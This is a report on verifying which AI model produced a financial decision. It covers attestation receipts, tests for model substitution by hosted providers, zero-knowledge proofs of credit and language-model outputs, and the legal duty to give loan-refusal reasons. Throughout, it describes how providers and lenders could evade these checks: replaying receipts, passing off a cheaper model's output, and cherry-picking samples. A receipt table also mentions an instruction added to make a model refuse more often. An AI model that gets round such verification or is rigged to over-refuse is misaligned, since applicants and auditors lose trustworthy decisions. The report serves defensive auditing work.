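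When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it, up to the scoring program. The processor signs these hashes, called measurements, and sends them to the verifier, which checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the measurements against the approved values. The verifier then reports the result to the lender.

The scoring company could save a signed measurement from a day when it ran the approved program, and send it again after installing a different one. The verifier therefore starts by sending a nonce, an unpredictable number that the processor must include in what it signs. This shows that the signature is newer than the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the signed values may be much older. A measurement taken at start-up would not reveal that an attacker took control of the program an hour later.

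### One credit score, from sealed application to signed receipt

Attesting the server is not enough to attest a particular score. The lender also needs a chain of signatures from the processor to the 30.4% on the applicant's file. One workable design has these steps:

1. The lender, or a verifier acting for it, sends the server a nonce.
2. Inside the protected environment, the scoring program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and releases the public one.
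3. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
4. The verifier checks this statement and tells the lender that the key belongs to the approved program.
5. The lender encrypts the application so that only the holder of the private key can open it. The scoring company's staff and the owner of the rented server cannot read it.
6. The program decrypts the application, runs the model and signs a receipt with its private key.

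The processor's statement covers the software loaded at launch, but a model's weights are often in a separate file that the program opens later. If the approved program accepts any weights file, the processor will sign the same statement whether the model is version 12 or version 13. The program therefore has to hash the weights itself and either reject an unapproved file or put the hash in the receipt, a step Two Sigma would have needed.

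| Missing from the receipt | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The company runs version 13 and presents the result as version 12's |
| Hash of the application | The lender attaches one applicant's receipt to another applicant's file |
| Prompt and settings | The company adds an instruction to a language model to refuse more often |
| The score itself | An employee changes 29.4% to 30.4% |
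| The lender's request number | The company answers a new request with an old receipt |

Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own, so a time in the receipt may be false. The lender can instead put the receipt in a log that a third party time-stamps. The lender should also store the processor's statement, because an auditor who has only the receipt cannot tell whose key signed it.

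A valid attestation chain is evidence of identity and execution, but it does not show that the inputs were correct. The company could also run the model five times and return only one receipt, unless the program numbers its runs and keeps the count across restarts.

### The cost in speed

A language model usually runs on graphics cards, so the protected environment has to include them. The processor and the graphics card each produce signed evidence, and they encrypt the data passing between them, which takes time.

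*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput (the amount of text generated per second) on Nvidia's H100 graphics card. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200.

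| Study | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, September 2025 | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 with Intel's TDX | 15.0% (7 billion parameters), 17.5% (30 billion) |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One to eight B200s with Intel's TDX | 1–3% tuned, 30–40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, while the table uses the normal speed. With a 17.5% slowdown, a set of alerts that normally takes ten hours to process would take about 12.

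The B200 results explain some of this spread. Protected mode adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction that the processor sends to the graphics card. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that sent about 181 instructions in each step, and it took 2.41 times as long in protected mode. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one unit, it took only 1.04 times as long. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from software that a firm can reconfigure. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in reporting low figures, but they publish results for the slow configurations as well as the fast ones. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, but this time should matter little to a lender because one attestation can cover thousands of scores in the design above.

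For a trader, delay may matter more than throughput. Wang and colleagues found that protected mode raised the average wait for the first word fragment by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. The machine also reached its limit at a lower load. With 32 concurrent requests, the larger model's median wait was 20.8 seconds in protected mode and 2.9 seconds without it. At 40 and 50 requests, when both versions were near their limits, the gap fell to about 10%. A firm that tests only under light load could buy too few machines.

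These benchmarks used test prompts and were not run on a bank's live systems. They show that the hardware is fast enough for many financial uses and that a firm can rent it. A bank may still have it only in a pilot rather than in production, so an auditor should ask which decisions have receipts. Chrapek and colleagues write that strict security requirements slow the adoption of language models in finance, and propose protected environments as a remedy.

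### What the lender still has to trust

The chip maker installs or certifies the key that signs the measurements. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign a statement for any program, so the lender has to trust how the maker manufactures its chips as well as how it designs them. The lender also has to trust the firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath everything the processor measures, and whoever supplied the approved values. If a developer approves a faulty update, as may have happened with Equifax's test code, the faulty program will still pass attestation.

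Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up, switched off, and they do not claim that their set-up was fully secure. Asad and Grunseid also assumed that the protection worked and measured only its effect on speed. A lender that adopts either configuration for its speed still has to check its security.

Researchers have broken attestation on some current hardware, and Intel and AMD have responded that attacks requiring physical access to a machine fall outside the protection they promise. How far an attestation can be trusted therefore depends partly on who holds the machine. Birkholz and colleagues say that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not one owned by someone else. A server in the lender's own building may be the safest choice for the lender, but it gives an auditor or a declined applicant the weakest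 evidence, because the lender has both the access and a possible motive to tamper with it. A machine run by a cloud company with no stake in the loan would give them better evidence.

### Testing which model a provider serves

Most hosted models come without hardware attestation. The bank sends a prompt with a model's name and gets text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves the named model produced the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls the problem model substitution. The provider might serve a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized version, which costs less to run because it stores the weights with fewer digits.

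A company hosting a model may alter its outputs unintentionally. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic took weeks to discover a bug that kept its models from choosing their most likely word fragments. It also cites tests of companies that host the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61% to 72% on measures of tool calling.

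Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Their preferred version of the test counts the positions at which two answers agree. Suppose that, within each set, two answers agree at 40 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sets agree at only 30. The distance between the sets is then 40 + 40 − 2 × 30 = 20. If the same model produced both sets, the distance should be near zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and flags the provider if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one.

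In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it told the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 apart only 75% of the time. Switching from the larger version to the smaller one would save a provider a lot of money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11 of them, for less than $1 per test.

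Because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a bank that ran it every week on an honest provider would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested.

An alarm may also have an innocent cause, because honest providers choose different settings, and these are hard to distinguish from a switch to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of model switches and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of changes in how much reasoning effort the same model used.

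*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for providers that use another model for only some of their answers. The tester runs the promised model and measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. A different temperature or default prompt tends to shift all the answers together, so the method adjusts for any common shift and then counts the answers that are still far from typical. On 26 services presumed honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

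In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. This weakness matters to an auditor because Han found that a change of release alone could change a verdict. In the same comparison, two older tests, model equality testing and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing in the settings where the researchers tried them, after adjusting them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

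Most of these tests require the bank to have a trusted copy of the model. For a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps secret, the bank can compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with the probabilities that some providers return along with the text, and detects changes as small as one step of additional training. *KBF* (2026) lists two other methods of this kind. Such comparisons can show that the service changed after the bank validated it, but not that the provider was serving the promised model when the bank validated it.

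### Checking a particular output

Those tests evaluate a provider from a batch of answers. Replaying an output can give more direct evidence, but rounding differs between machines, so the replay may not match exactly even if the provider was honest. Several methods therefore check whether a mismatch is small enough for rounding to explain.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal state while it generates an answer. Every 32 tokens (word fragments), the software records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. An answer of 640 tokens therefore needs about 5 kilobytes. A verifier with the same weights runs the model on the prompt and the finished answer, recalculates the values and compares them with the saved ones. This is faster than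 generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once.

The check rejects an output if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially in size. In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 did. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. They report no false alarms and no missed substitutions. But they chose the limit of 38 after analysing the honest runs, so a test on new hardware might produce false alarms. They also expect small changes to the prompt or the weights to be much harder to detect.

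Karvonen and colleagues identify a more basic gap. A provider could have a cheap model write the refusal, then run the promised model over the finished text to produce a correct fingerprint. The check shows only that the promised model processed the text, so it would pass even though another model wrote it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by using the seed. Many systems choose the next word fragment by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise, and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "decline", 7.30 for "refer" and 4.20 for "approve". If the provider returns "refer", rounding could easily explain the difference of 0.01, but if it returns "approve", the difference of 3.11 is too large to be due to rounding.

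In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98% of fragments matched exactly when the provider was honest. With 300 fragments, it could distinguish a heavily quantized model's output from honest output almost perfectly. Subtler changes to how the system stored its intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 fragments to detect, and for one model the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Token-DiFR may therefore be able to detect a crude substitution from a refusal letter, but not from a one-word verdict. Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares compressed internal states, needed only two fragments to detect heavy quantization. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the system chose the words.

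*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a Merkle root of the model's internal traces before the verifier picks which ones to inspect. The provider then cannot prepare traces only for the parts under inspection. It could still run the promised model alongside the substitute and publish the promised model's traces, but this would save it no money.

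### How many outputs to re-run

The bank can check a random sample of outputs. Suppose it re-runs each output with a probability of 1%, and the provider has substituted 300 of them. The bank has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. This chance does not depend on the total number of outputs, which affects only how many the bank must re-run. On average, that is 100 for 10,000 outputs and 10,000 for a million.

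| Substituted outputs | Chance of catching at least one by re-running 1% | Share to re-run for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the check detects every substituted output. If it detects only 70%, the chance of detecting at least one substitution among the 300 falls to 88% (1 − 0.993^300). If the check wrongly flags one honest output in 1,000, a bank that re-runs 10,000 will get about ten false alarms, which it will need to investigate before accusing anyone. The bank may have to pool several short outputs into one test, in which case the table does not apply.

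The provider must also be unable to predict which outputs the bank will check, so the bank should choose them at random after receiving the answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that a bank can check some services today with temperature-zero requests, which need no seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the promised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Random checks are good at detecting recurring problems, but they rarely help settle a dispute over a single decision. If a bank re-runs a random 1% of its decisions, a refusal that an applicant challenges has only a 1% chance of being among them. The bank can re-run that refusal on request, but only if it kept the prompt, output, settings and seed.

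### What the provider has to grant

| Check | What the provider supplies | What the tester also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Answers from a trusted copy |
| API-TAIL | Text | The weights |
| Log probability tracking | Text and probabilities | Earlier results from the same service |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | Text and internal fingerprints | The weights |
| Token-DiFR | Text, sampling code and control of the seed | The weights |
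| Remote attestation | Signed hardware evidence and receipts | Approved hashes of the program and weights |

For an open-weight model, the bank can download the weights and needs only modest cooperation. It also needs hardware that can run the model, and a bank with enough hardware might prefer to host the model itself. Several banks could split the cost of one auditor to test a provider they all use.

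A bank cannrun most of these checks on a closed model. The provider could use TOPLOC or DiFR to monitor its own service, or give an independent auditor access to the weights under a duty of confidentiality. Attestation does not require disclosing the weights, because the bank needs only their hash, but someone the bank trusts must confirm that the hash belongs to the model it validated. Most British firms rely on vendors' assurances and contract terms for the important systems they buy, so the contract is the natural place to require receipts, a fixed seed or access for an auditor.

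## Cryptographic proofs for credit models

A lender can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed model gave a certain result for a certain application, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Generating a proof takes seconds for small credit models but often minutes for language models.

### Proving one refusal

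The applicant with the 30.4% estimate has debts of 0.60 of income, with a weight of 1.5. A short credit history counts as 1, with a weight of 0.27, and the constant is −2.0. The lender declines anyone above 30%, which is the same as declining anyone whose total *z* is above −0.8473, so the proof can skip the conversion to a probability. It then takes five steps:

1. Before the application arrives, the lender commits to the weights, the constant and the threshold.
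2. The lender converts the decimals to whole numbers, because proof systems work with whole numbers. It multiplies the weights and inputs by 100, and the constant and threshold by 10,000 to match the products. The total is 150 × 60 + 27 × 100 − 20,000 = −8,300, and the threshold is −8,473.
3. The lender writes the calculation as constraints, which are equations that use only addition and multiplication. The total is 173 above the threshold, so the lender supplies 173 in binary, 10101101. The constraints check that each digit *b* satisfies *b* × *b* = *b*, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits add up to the difference. Binary digits cannot add up to a negative number, so the lender could not do this for an applicant below the threshold.
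4. The lender's software turns the constraints into polynomials and proves that they match at a random point.
5. The verifier checks this short proof against the commitment, the application and the refusal.

Checking one random point is enough because different polynomials are equal at few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only at 1 and 2, so a check at a random whole number from 1 to a million has only a two-in-a-million chance of missing the difference. Real systems use a far larger range and calculate the point from a hash of the lender's commitments, so the lender can't choose it.

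Rounding can change the decision. If debts fall to 58% of income, the total is −8,600 and the lender approves the loan. But if the lender keeps only one decimal place, 0.58 becomes 0.6 and 0.27 becomes 0.3. The total is then 15 × 6 + 3 × 10 − 200 = −80, which is above the rounded threshold of −85, so the lender declines the loan. The proof would be valid either way because it concerns the rounded model, so the lender has to use that model for its actual decisions.

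The numbers in a proof also wrap around, like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system in which counting returns to zero at 2,130,706,433, so −127 and 2,130,706,306 are the same number. The applicant with debts of 58% is 127 below the threshold. If the constraints allowed the difference 31 binary digits, the lender could pass −127 off as a large positive number and prove a refusal that the model never gave. Limiting the difference to 16 digits prevents this. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps in earlier proof systems that a cheating model owner could exploit, including a comparison that could be reversed in this way.

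### Approval gaps and calibration on mortgage data

A supervisor may care more about how a model treats thousands of applicants than about one refusal. Banks often have to hand over model weights and customer records so that an examiner can confirm a figure such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried to prove such a figure without revealing either. They took 409,905 applications from American mortgage filings for 2022 and trained a logistic regression on income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They then proved the gap between the approval rates of white and non-white applicants.

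The 32,768 applications were divided into 32 chunks of 1,024, and the counts for each group were proved in each chunk. Anyone can add up these counts to calculate the gap. The same method was used for calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes.

| | Approval gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one chunk | 3.7–4.0 seconds | 14.7 seconds |
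| Time to check all 32 proofs | Under 2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Size of all 32 proofs | About 25 MB | About 25 MB |
| Proven value | 0.0624 | 0.3336 |
| Value on all 102,477 test applications | 0.0653 | 0.3359 |

The proven gap was within 0.0029 of the gap across the full set of test applications, and sampling probably explains most of the difference. For calibration, ordinary software gave 0.3340 on the same 32,768 applications, so the proof's arithmetic accounted for less than 0.0004 of the difference.

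The formula for calibration error is a bigger worry because it compares the average predicted probability in each band with the share of correct predictions. If the probability is the chance of approval, a perfectly calibrated model can score badly. For applicants with a 20% chance of approval, the model would predict denial and be right 80% of the time, and the formula would count the difference as an error of 60 percentage points. A proof certifies that the formula was computed correctly, even if the formula is unsuitable.

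Two simpler designs failed before the researchers settled on chunks. In one, they added all the applications in a single operation, and the total exceeded the range that their software, EZKL, had prepared for. The average error was 29% with 2,048 applications, 4% with 4,096 and 98% with 8,192. In the other, they added the numbers in pairs, then added the results in pairs, and so on. This gave the right answer for 64 applications, but with 1,024 or more, EZKL did not finish preparing the constraints within the time limits of 90 to 280 seconds. The researchers caution that this may be a limitation of EZKL and not of the design.

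The chunked design also failed at first because one chunk did not finish even with a 300-second limit. It contained an application whose loan-to-value ratio was about 2,932 standard deviations from the average, probably because a placeholder code had survived data cleaning. The researchers limited each input to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data and published those limits. All 32 proofs then worked, and the gap on the full test data fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653.

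They blame the single outlier for distorting both the model's weights and the gap. This can't be right, because the outlier was in the test data and so had no influence on the weights, and one application can move the gap by only about 0.00005. Limiting other extreme values must have caused most of the change. Cleaning the data therefore affected the fairness figure far more than the proof's rounding did, so a supervisor would need to approve the cleaning rules as well as the proof.

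ZK-SR117 is named after SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk that regulators replaced in April 2026. Uddin and colleagues mapped nine controls to statements that a bank could prove or sign, but they built only two and did not build a separate commitment to the weights. A proof from one version of their model failed against another version's verification key, as it should. An examiner would still need evidence that the key belongs to the model in live use.

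### Proofs of training and fairness

Lenders often use gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression. EZKL rejected a model with ten small trees when Uddin and colleagues tried to load it. Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at JPMorgan, wrote their own constraints for XGBoost, a widely used program for training such trees. They use these constraints to prove that a hidden model was trained on committed data by a stated procedure.

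ZKBoost starts from the finished trees because repeating the whole training inside a proof would take too much computation. It runs every training record through the trees, rebuilds the totals at each branch, and checks that no other split would have scored better. For 100 trees and a dataset of about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one. The two computers exchanged 61 GB of data. Training with whole numbers instead of decimals changed the accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

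A bank that edited a model's parameters after training could not produce a ZKBoost proof for the edited version. But the verifier must exchange messages with the bank throughout the proof, so it convinces only that verifier. An applicant who complained the next year could not check it. The bank would need a second proof to show that the trained model had scored the applicant.

Fairness proofs can handle larger models if they avoid scoring individual applicants. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population. Suppose one group's average debt-to-income ratio is 4 percentage points higher than another's, and short credit histories are 10 percentage points more common in that group. In the two-input model, the groups' average *z* then differs by 1.5 × 0.04 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.087. Because the conversion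 from *z* to a probability is nonlinear, *FairZK* also uses how far members of each group can be from the group's average.

FairZK's result covers any population with the same totals, whereas ZK-SR117 covers only the applications in its sample. But FairZK limits only the difference between the groups' average outputs, so two groups with the same average output can still have different approval rates if a larger share of one group is above the lender's cutoff.

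| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-SR117 | Approval gap in 32,768 applications | Logistic regression with 4 inputs | About 2 minutes |
| ZKBoost | Correct training | 100 trees of depth 5 | 22–38 minutes on credit data |
| FairProof | Similar treatment of similar people | Neural network with 130 parameters | Several minutes |
| FairZK | Limit on the difference between groups | Neural network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

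The FairProof figures come from Zhang and colleagues. ZKMLOps applies proofs throughout a model's life cycle for audits of financial risk under the EU AI Act. Uddin and colleagues describe it as a feasibility test of the protocol and note that it does not translate each rule into its own proof.

### What it costs to prove a language model's output

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for language models of useful size. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for ZKTorch on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

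Such figures depend heavily on the hardware and on what the researchers time. For zkLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens, excluding the one-off preparation. The latter time was 341 times as long as running the model.

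In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and anyone can check it in 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

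Solberg notes that FlashProve averages nine seconds per proof when it handles requests in batches of 24. At that rate a batch takes nearly four minutes, so a bank would wait longer than nine seconds for a proof. FlashProve also uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics card time as a fast system needs to process the same text without a proof.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. Each proof is 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

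Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This removes the rounding differences that make language models hard to replay, but the whole-number version doesn't always write the same text as the original. On a standard text, the whole-number version in Sable chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token. A bank therefore has to validate the whole-number version and use it for its decisions, rather than run the ordinary model and prove the output later.

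In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes to avoid this by checking random parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for small rounding errors. The guarantee is weaker, because with the standard settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a lighter version with 153 samples took 450 seconds of graphics card time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

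### Trades, loans and alerts

How fast a proof must be depends on whether the firm needs it before acting. In the invented purchase of 9,000 shares, 19 seconds passed between the market price and the order. Sable would have needed several times as long to produce a proof, and longer still for a realistic prompt. The average call in the cryptocurrency test by Tian and colleagues used about 14,300 tokens, which would take Sable almost six minutes to prove. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens. A trading firm would have to send the order first and prove the model's output afterwards.

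Firms also trade on smaller models that process a series of prices. *zkRNN* (Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs for recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time. For series of up to 256 steps, a proof is about 18 KB and takes less than 10 seconds to check. That is too slow for a firm that trades within milliseconds, though a fund that trades more slowly might wait that long.

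Proofs are easier to use in credit scoring. ZK-SR117 took under four seconds to prove calculations covering 1,024 applications, so an online lender with a similar model could attach a proof to its decision almost immediately. If a language model reads the application, the proof would take minutes, but the lender could send it after the decision.

Alerts leave more time for proving, since investigators may have one to three days to clear a case. The limit is then how many proofs the hardware can generate. One graphics card running Sable could prove about 930 answers of 4,096 tokens in 24 hours, which would roughly match one officer approving forty closures an hour. An agent that calls the model ten times for each alert would need ten cards to maintain that rate.

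The bank can reduce this work by proving only the decisions that someone challenges. It would log the inputs and commit to the log when it makes each decision, then generate a proof if someone complains. This works because a whole-number model gives the same result months later. However, the bank would have to keep the weights and the random values used in its commitments.

### Proofs compared with hardware attestation

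| | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The chip maker, the firmware and whoever holds the machine |
| Speed with language models | Tens to hundreds of times the normal computing time | 1–18% slower in most tests, up to 40% with standard software |
| Secrecy | Hides the weights from the verifier | Can also hide the application from the company that runs the model |
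| Engineering | New constraints for each type of model | Mostly ordinary software |

A proof avoids the risk that someone extracts a signing key from a chip, but it still requires trust. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove their protocol secure, but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program all match. ZK-SR117 also relies on public numbers from a joint ceremony, whose participants could forge proofs if they had all kept and pooled their secret contributions.

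A scoring company has to read an application to prove that it computed the score correctly. A lender that wants to keep its customers' finances from an outside provider therefore has a reason to use secure hardware, even if proofs come to need little computation.

Uddin and colleagues leave the choice between proofs and hardware attestation to supervisors, and do not claim that proofs are strictly better. At present, hardware is more practical for a language model that handles every alert. Proofs suit a small credit model better, because proving its outputs takes little computation and a declined applicant has little reason to trust a machine that the lender controls.

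### False inputs and favourable samples

A proof of a refusal, like an attestation, is valid even if a clerk mistyped the applicant's debts. A credit bureau could sign the data it supplies, and the proof's constraints could include a check of that signature. This would detect the clerk's error, but not wrong scores that the bureau itself calculated, as happened at Equifax.

A bank can also choose the test data. Uddin and colleagues intended the examiner to supply a random number that determines which applications the proof covers. In their experiment, they used a fixed piece of text instead and did not commit to the full set of applications. Their figures imply that the gap averages 0.0653 across random samples of 32,768 applications, with a standard deviation of about 0.0057. With a limit of 0.05, one random sample would pass about 0.4% of the time. But a bank that drew 1,000 samples and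 proved only the one with the smallest gap would have about a 97% chance of passing. It could find that sample quickly, because it wouldn't need to prove the other 999.

To prevent this, the bank must commit to all its applications before anyone can know the random number. An examiner who can choose when to issue the number could also wait for one that favours the bank, so Uddin and colleagues propose fixing the dates in advance and using a public source of randomness. They have not built this part.

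Even an honestly drawn sample can be too small to reliably detect a gap above the limit. In their simulations of a 5% limit, a true gap of 7% triggered a warning 89% of the time with 32,768 applications, but only 13% of the time with 1,024.

A proof also doesn't improve a poor model. Uddin and colleagues' model failed the illustrative limits they chose for both the approval gap and calibration. Those two proofs are useful because they reveal the failures, but a supervisor who set looser limits would have received equally valid proofs that the model passed.

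### Proving the reason together with the score

The lender could send the letter giving an unstable job as the reason along with a valid proof of the 30.4% score, because the proof covers only the score. For the proof to cover the reason too, the lender has to calculate the reason inside the proof.

For a linear model, this takes little extra work. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant has debts of 40% of income and 30% of applicants have a short credit history. In the whole numbers from the earlier proof, the debts contribute 150 × (60 − 40) = 3,000 and the credit history 27 × (100 − 30) = 1,890. The lender can then prove that 3,000 is larger the same way it proved the total was above the threshold.

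It also has to commit to the averages in advance. If it could change the average debts to 50% after seeing the application, the debts would contribute only 1,500, and it could give the credit history as the main reason.

SHAP values are much harder to prove for tree models. Exact values for the 17 inputs in Pratama and Tseng's credit model would require up to 2^17, or 131,072, combinations of inputs. If each combination took as long to prove as one application in ZK-SR117, the proof for a single applicant would take over eight minutes, and tree models need more constraints than a regression with four inputs. Faster ways to calculate SHAP for trees exist, but someone would have to write constraints for them. The lender could instead average over a random selection of orders, provided it can't choose the selection.

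None of the systems described above proves a feature attribution. ExpProof, a 2025 system, was designed to prove LIME explanations of a hidden model. Even when a LIME explanation is proven, SHAP might have given a different main reason.

A lender could also prove that a particular language model wrote the text of the letter, but that wouldn't make the text true. It is safer to use the proof to select a reason from a fixed list and then print the standard wording for that reason.

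A counterfactual is easier to prove than an attribution. The lender runs the committed model twice, once with debts of 60% of income and once with 58%, and proves that the model declines the first application and approves the second. This takes one extra run, whatever type of model the lender uses. The applicant can then check the statement "we would have approved the loan if your debts had been 58% of your income" without seeing the weights or taking the lender's word for it.

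## What laws and supervisors require

American and European laws require lenders to give the real reasons for refusing a loan, and other rules require financial firms to keep records and test their models. A lender could also prove to a declined applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been 58% of income, but no law requires this. Statutes, regulations and court rulings bind firms, while supervisory guidance mostly describes what examiners may look at.

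### Reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles declined applicants in the United States to specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give their principal reasons and does not let them say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so American law already requires reasons to be faithful. The letter that cited an unstable job would break this rule because employment was not an input.

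The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may list only "length of residence", for example. A lender whose language model often gets the direction of an effect wrong could print only the names of the factors, which would make its letters less helpful but more often true.

Lenders can also choose how to select the principal reasons. The commentary lets them compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just qualified, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons. For the applicant with debts of 60% of income, the debts were the main reason in the earlier comparison with the average applicant. If those who only just qualified had average debts of 75% of income, and 10% of them had a short credit history, the debts would count in the applicant's favour and the applicant's short history would be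 the only reason left. A letter based on either comparison would satisfy the commentary, so an auditor has to know which one the lender used.

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct guidance on AI, but has since withdrawn it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form when the real reason was missing, as Earnest's employees allegedly did with their menu. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second in the same batch.

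Withdrawing the circulars did not change the law they interpreted. The wording both circulars relied on is still in Regulation B and its commentary, and it contains no exception for complex models. Federal enforcement may be less likely, but Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that the CFPB also withdrew an interpretive rule on the states' authority to enforce federal consumer law, so states may face more challenges to that authority.

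In the European Union, credit applicants rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions and gives people a right to information about them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use. It could argue that only the bank made a decision, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The agency therefore has to explain the score even if a person at the bank signs the refusal.

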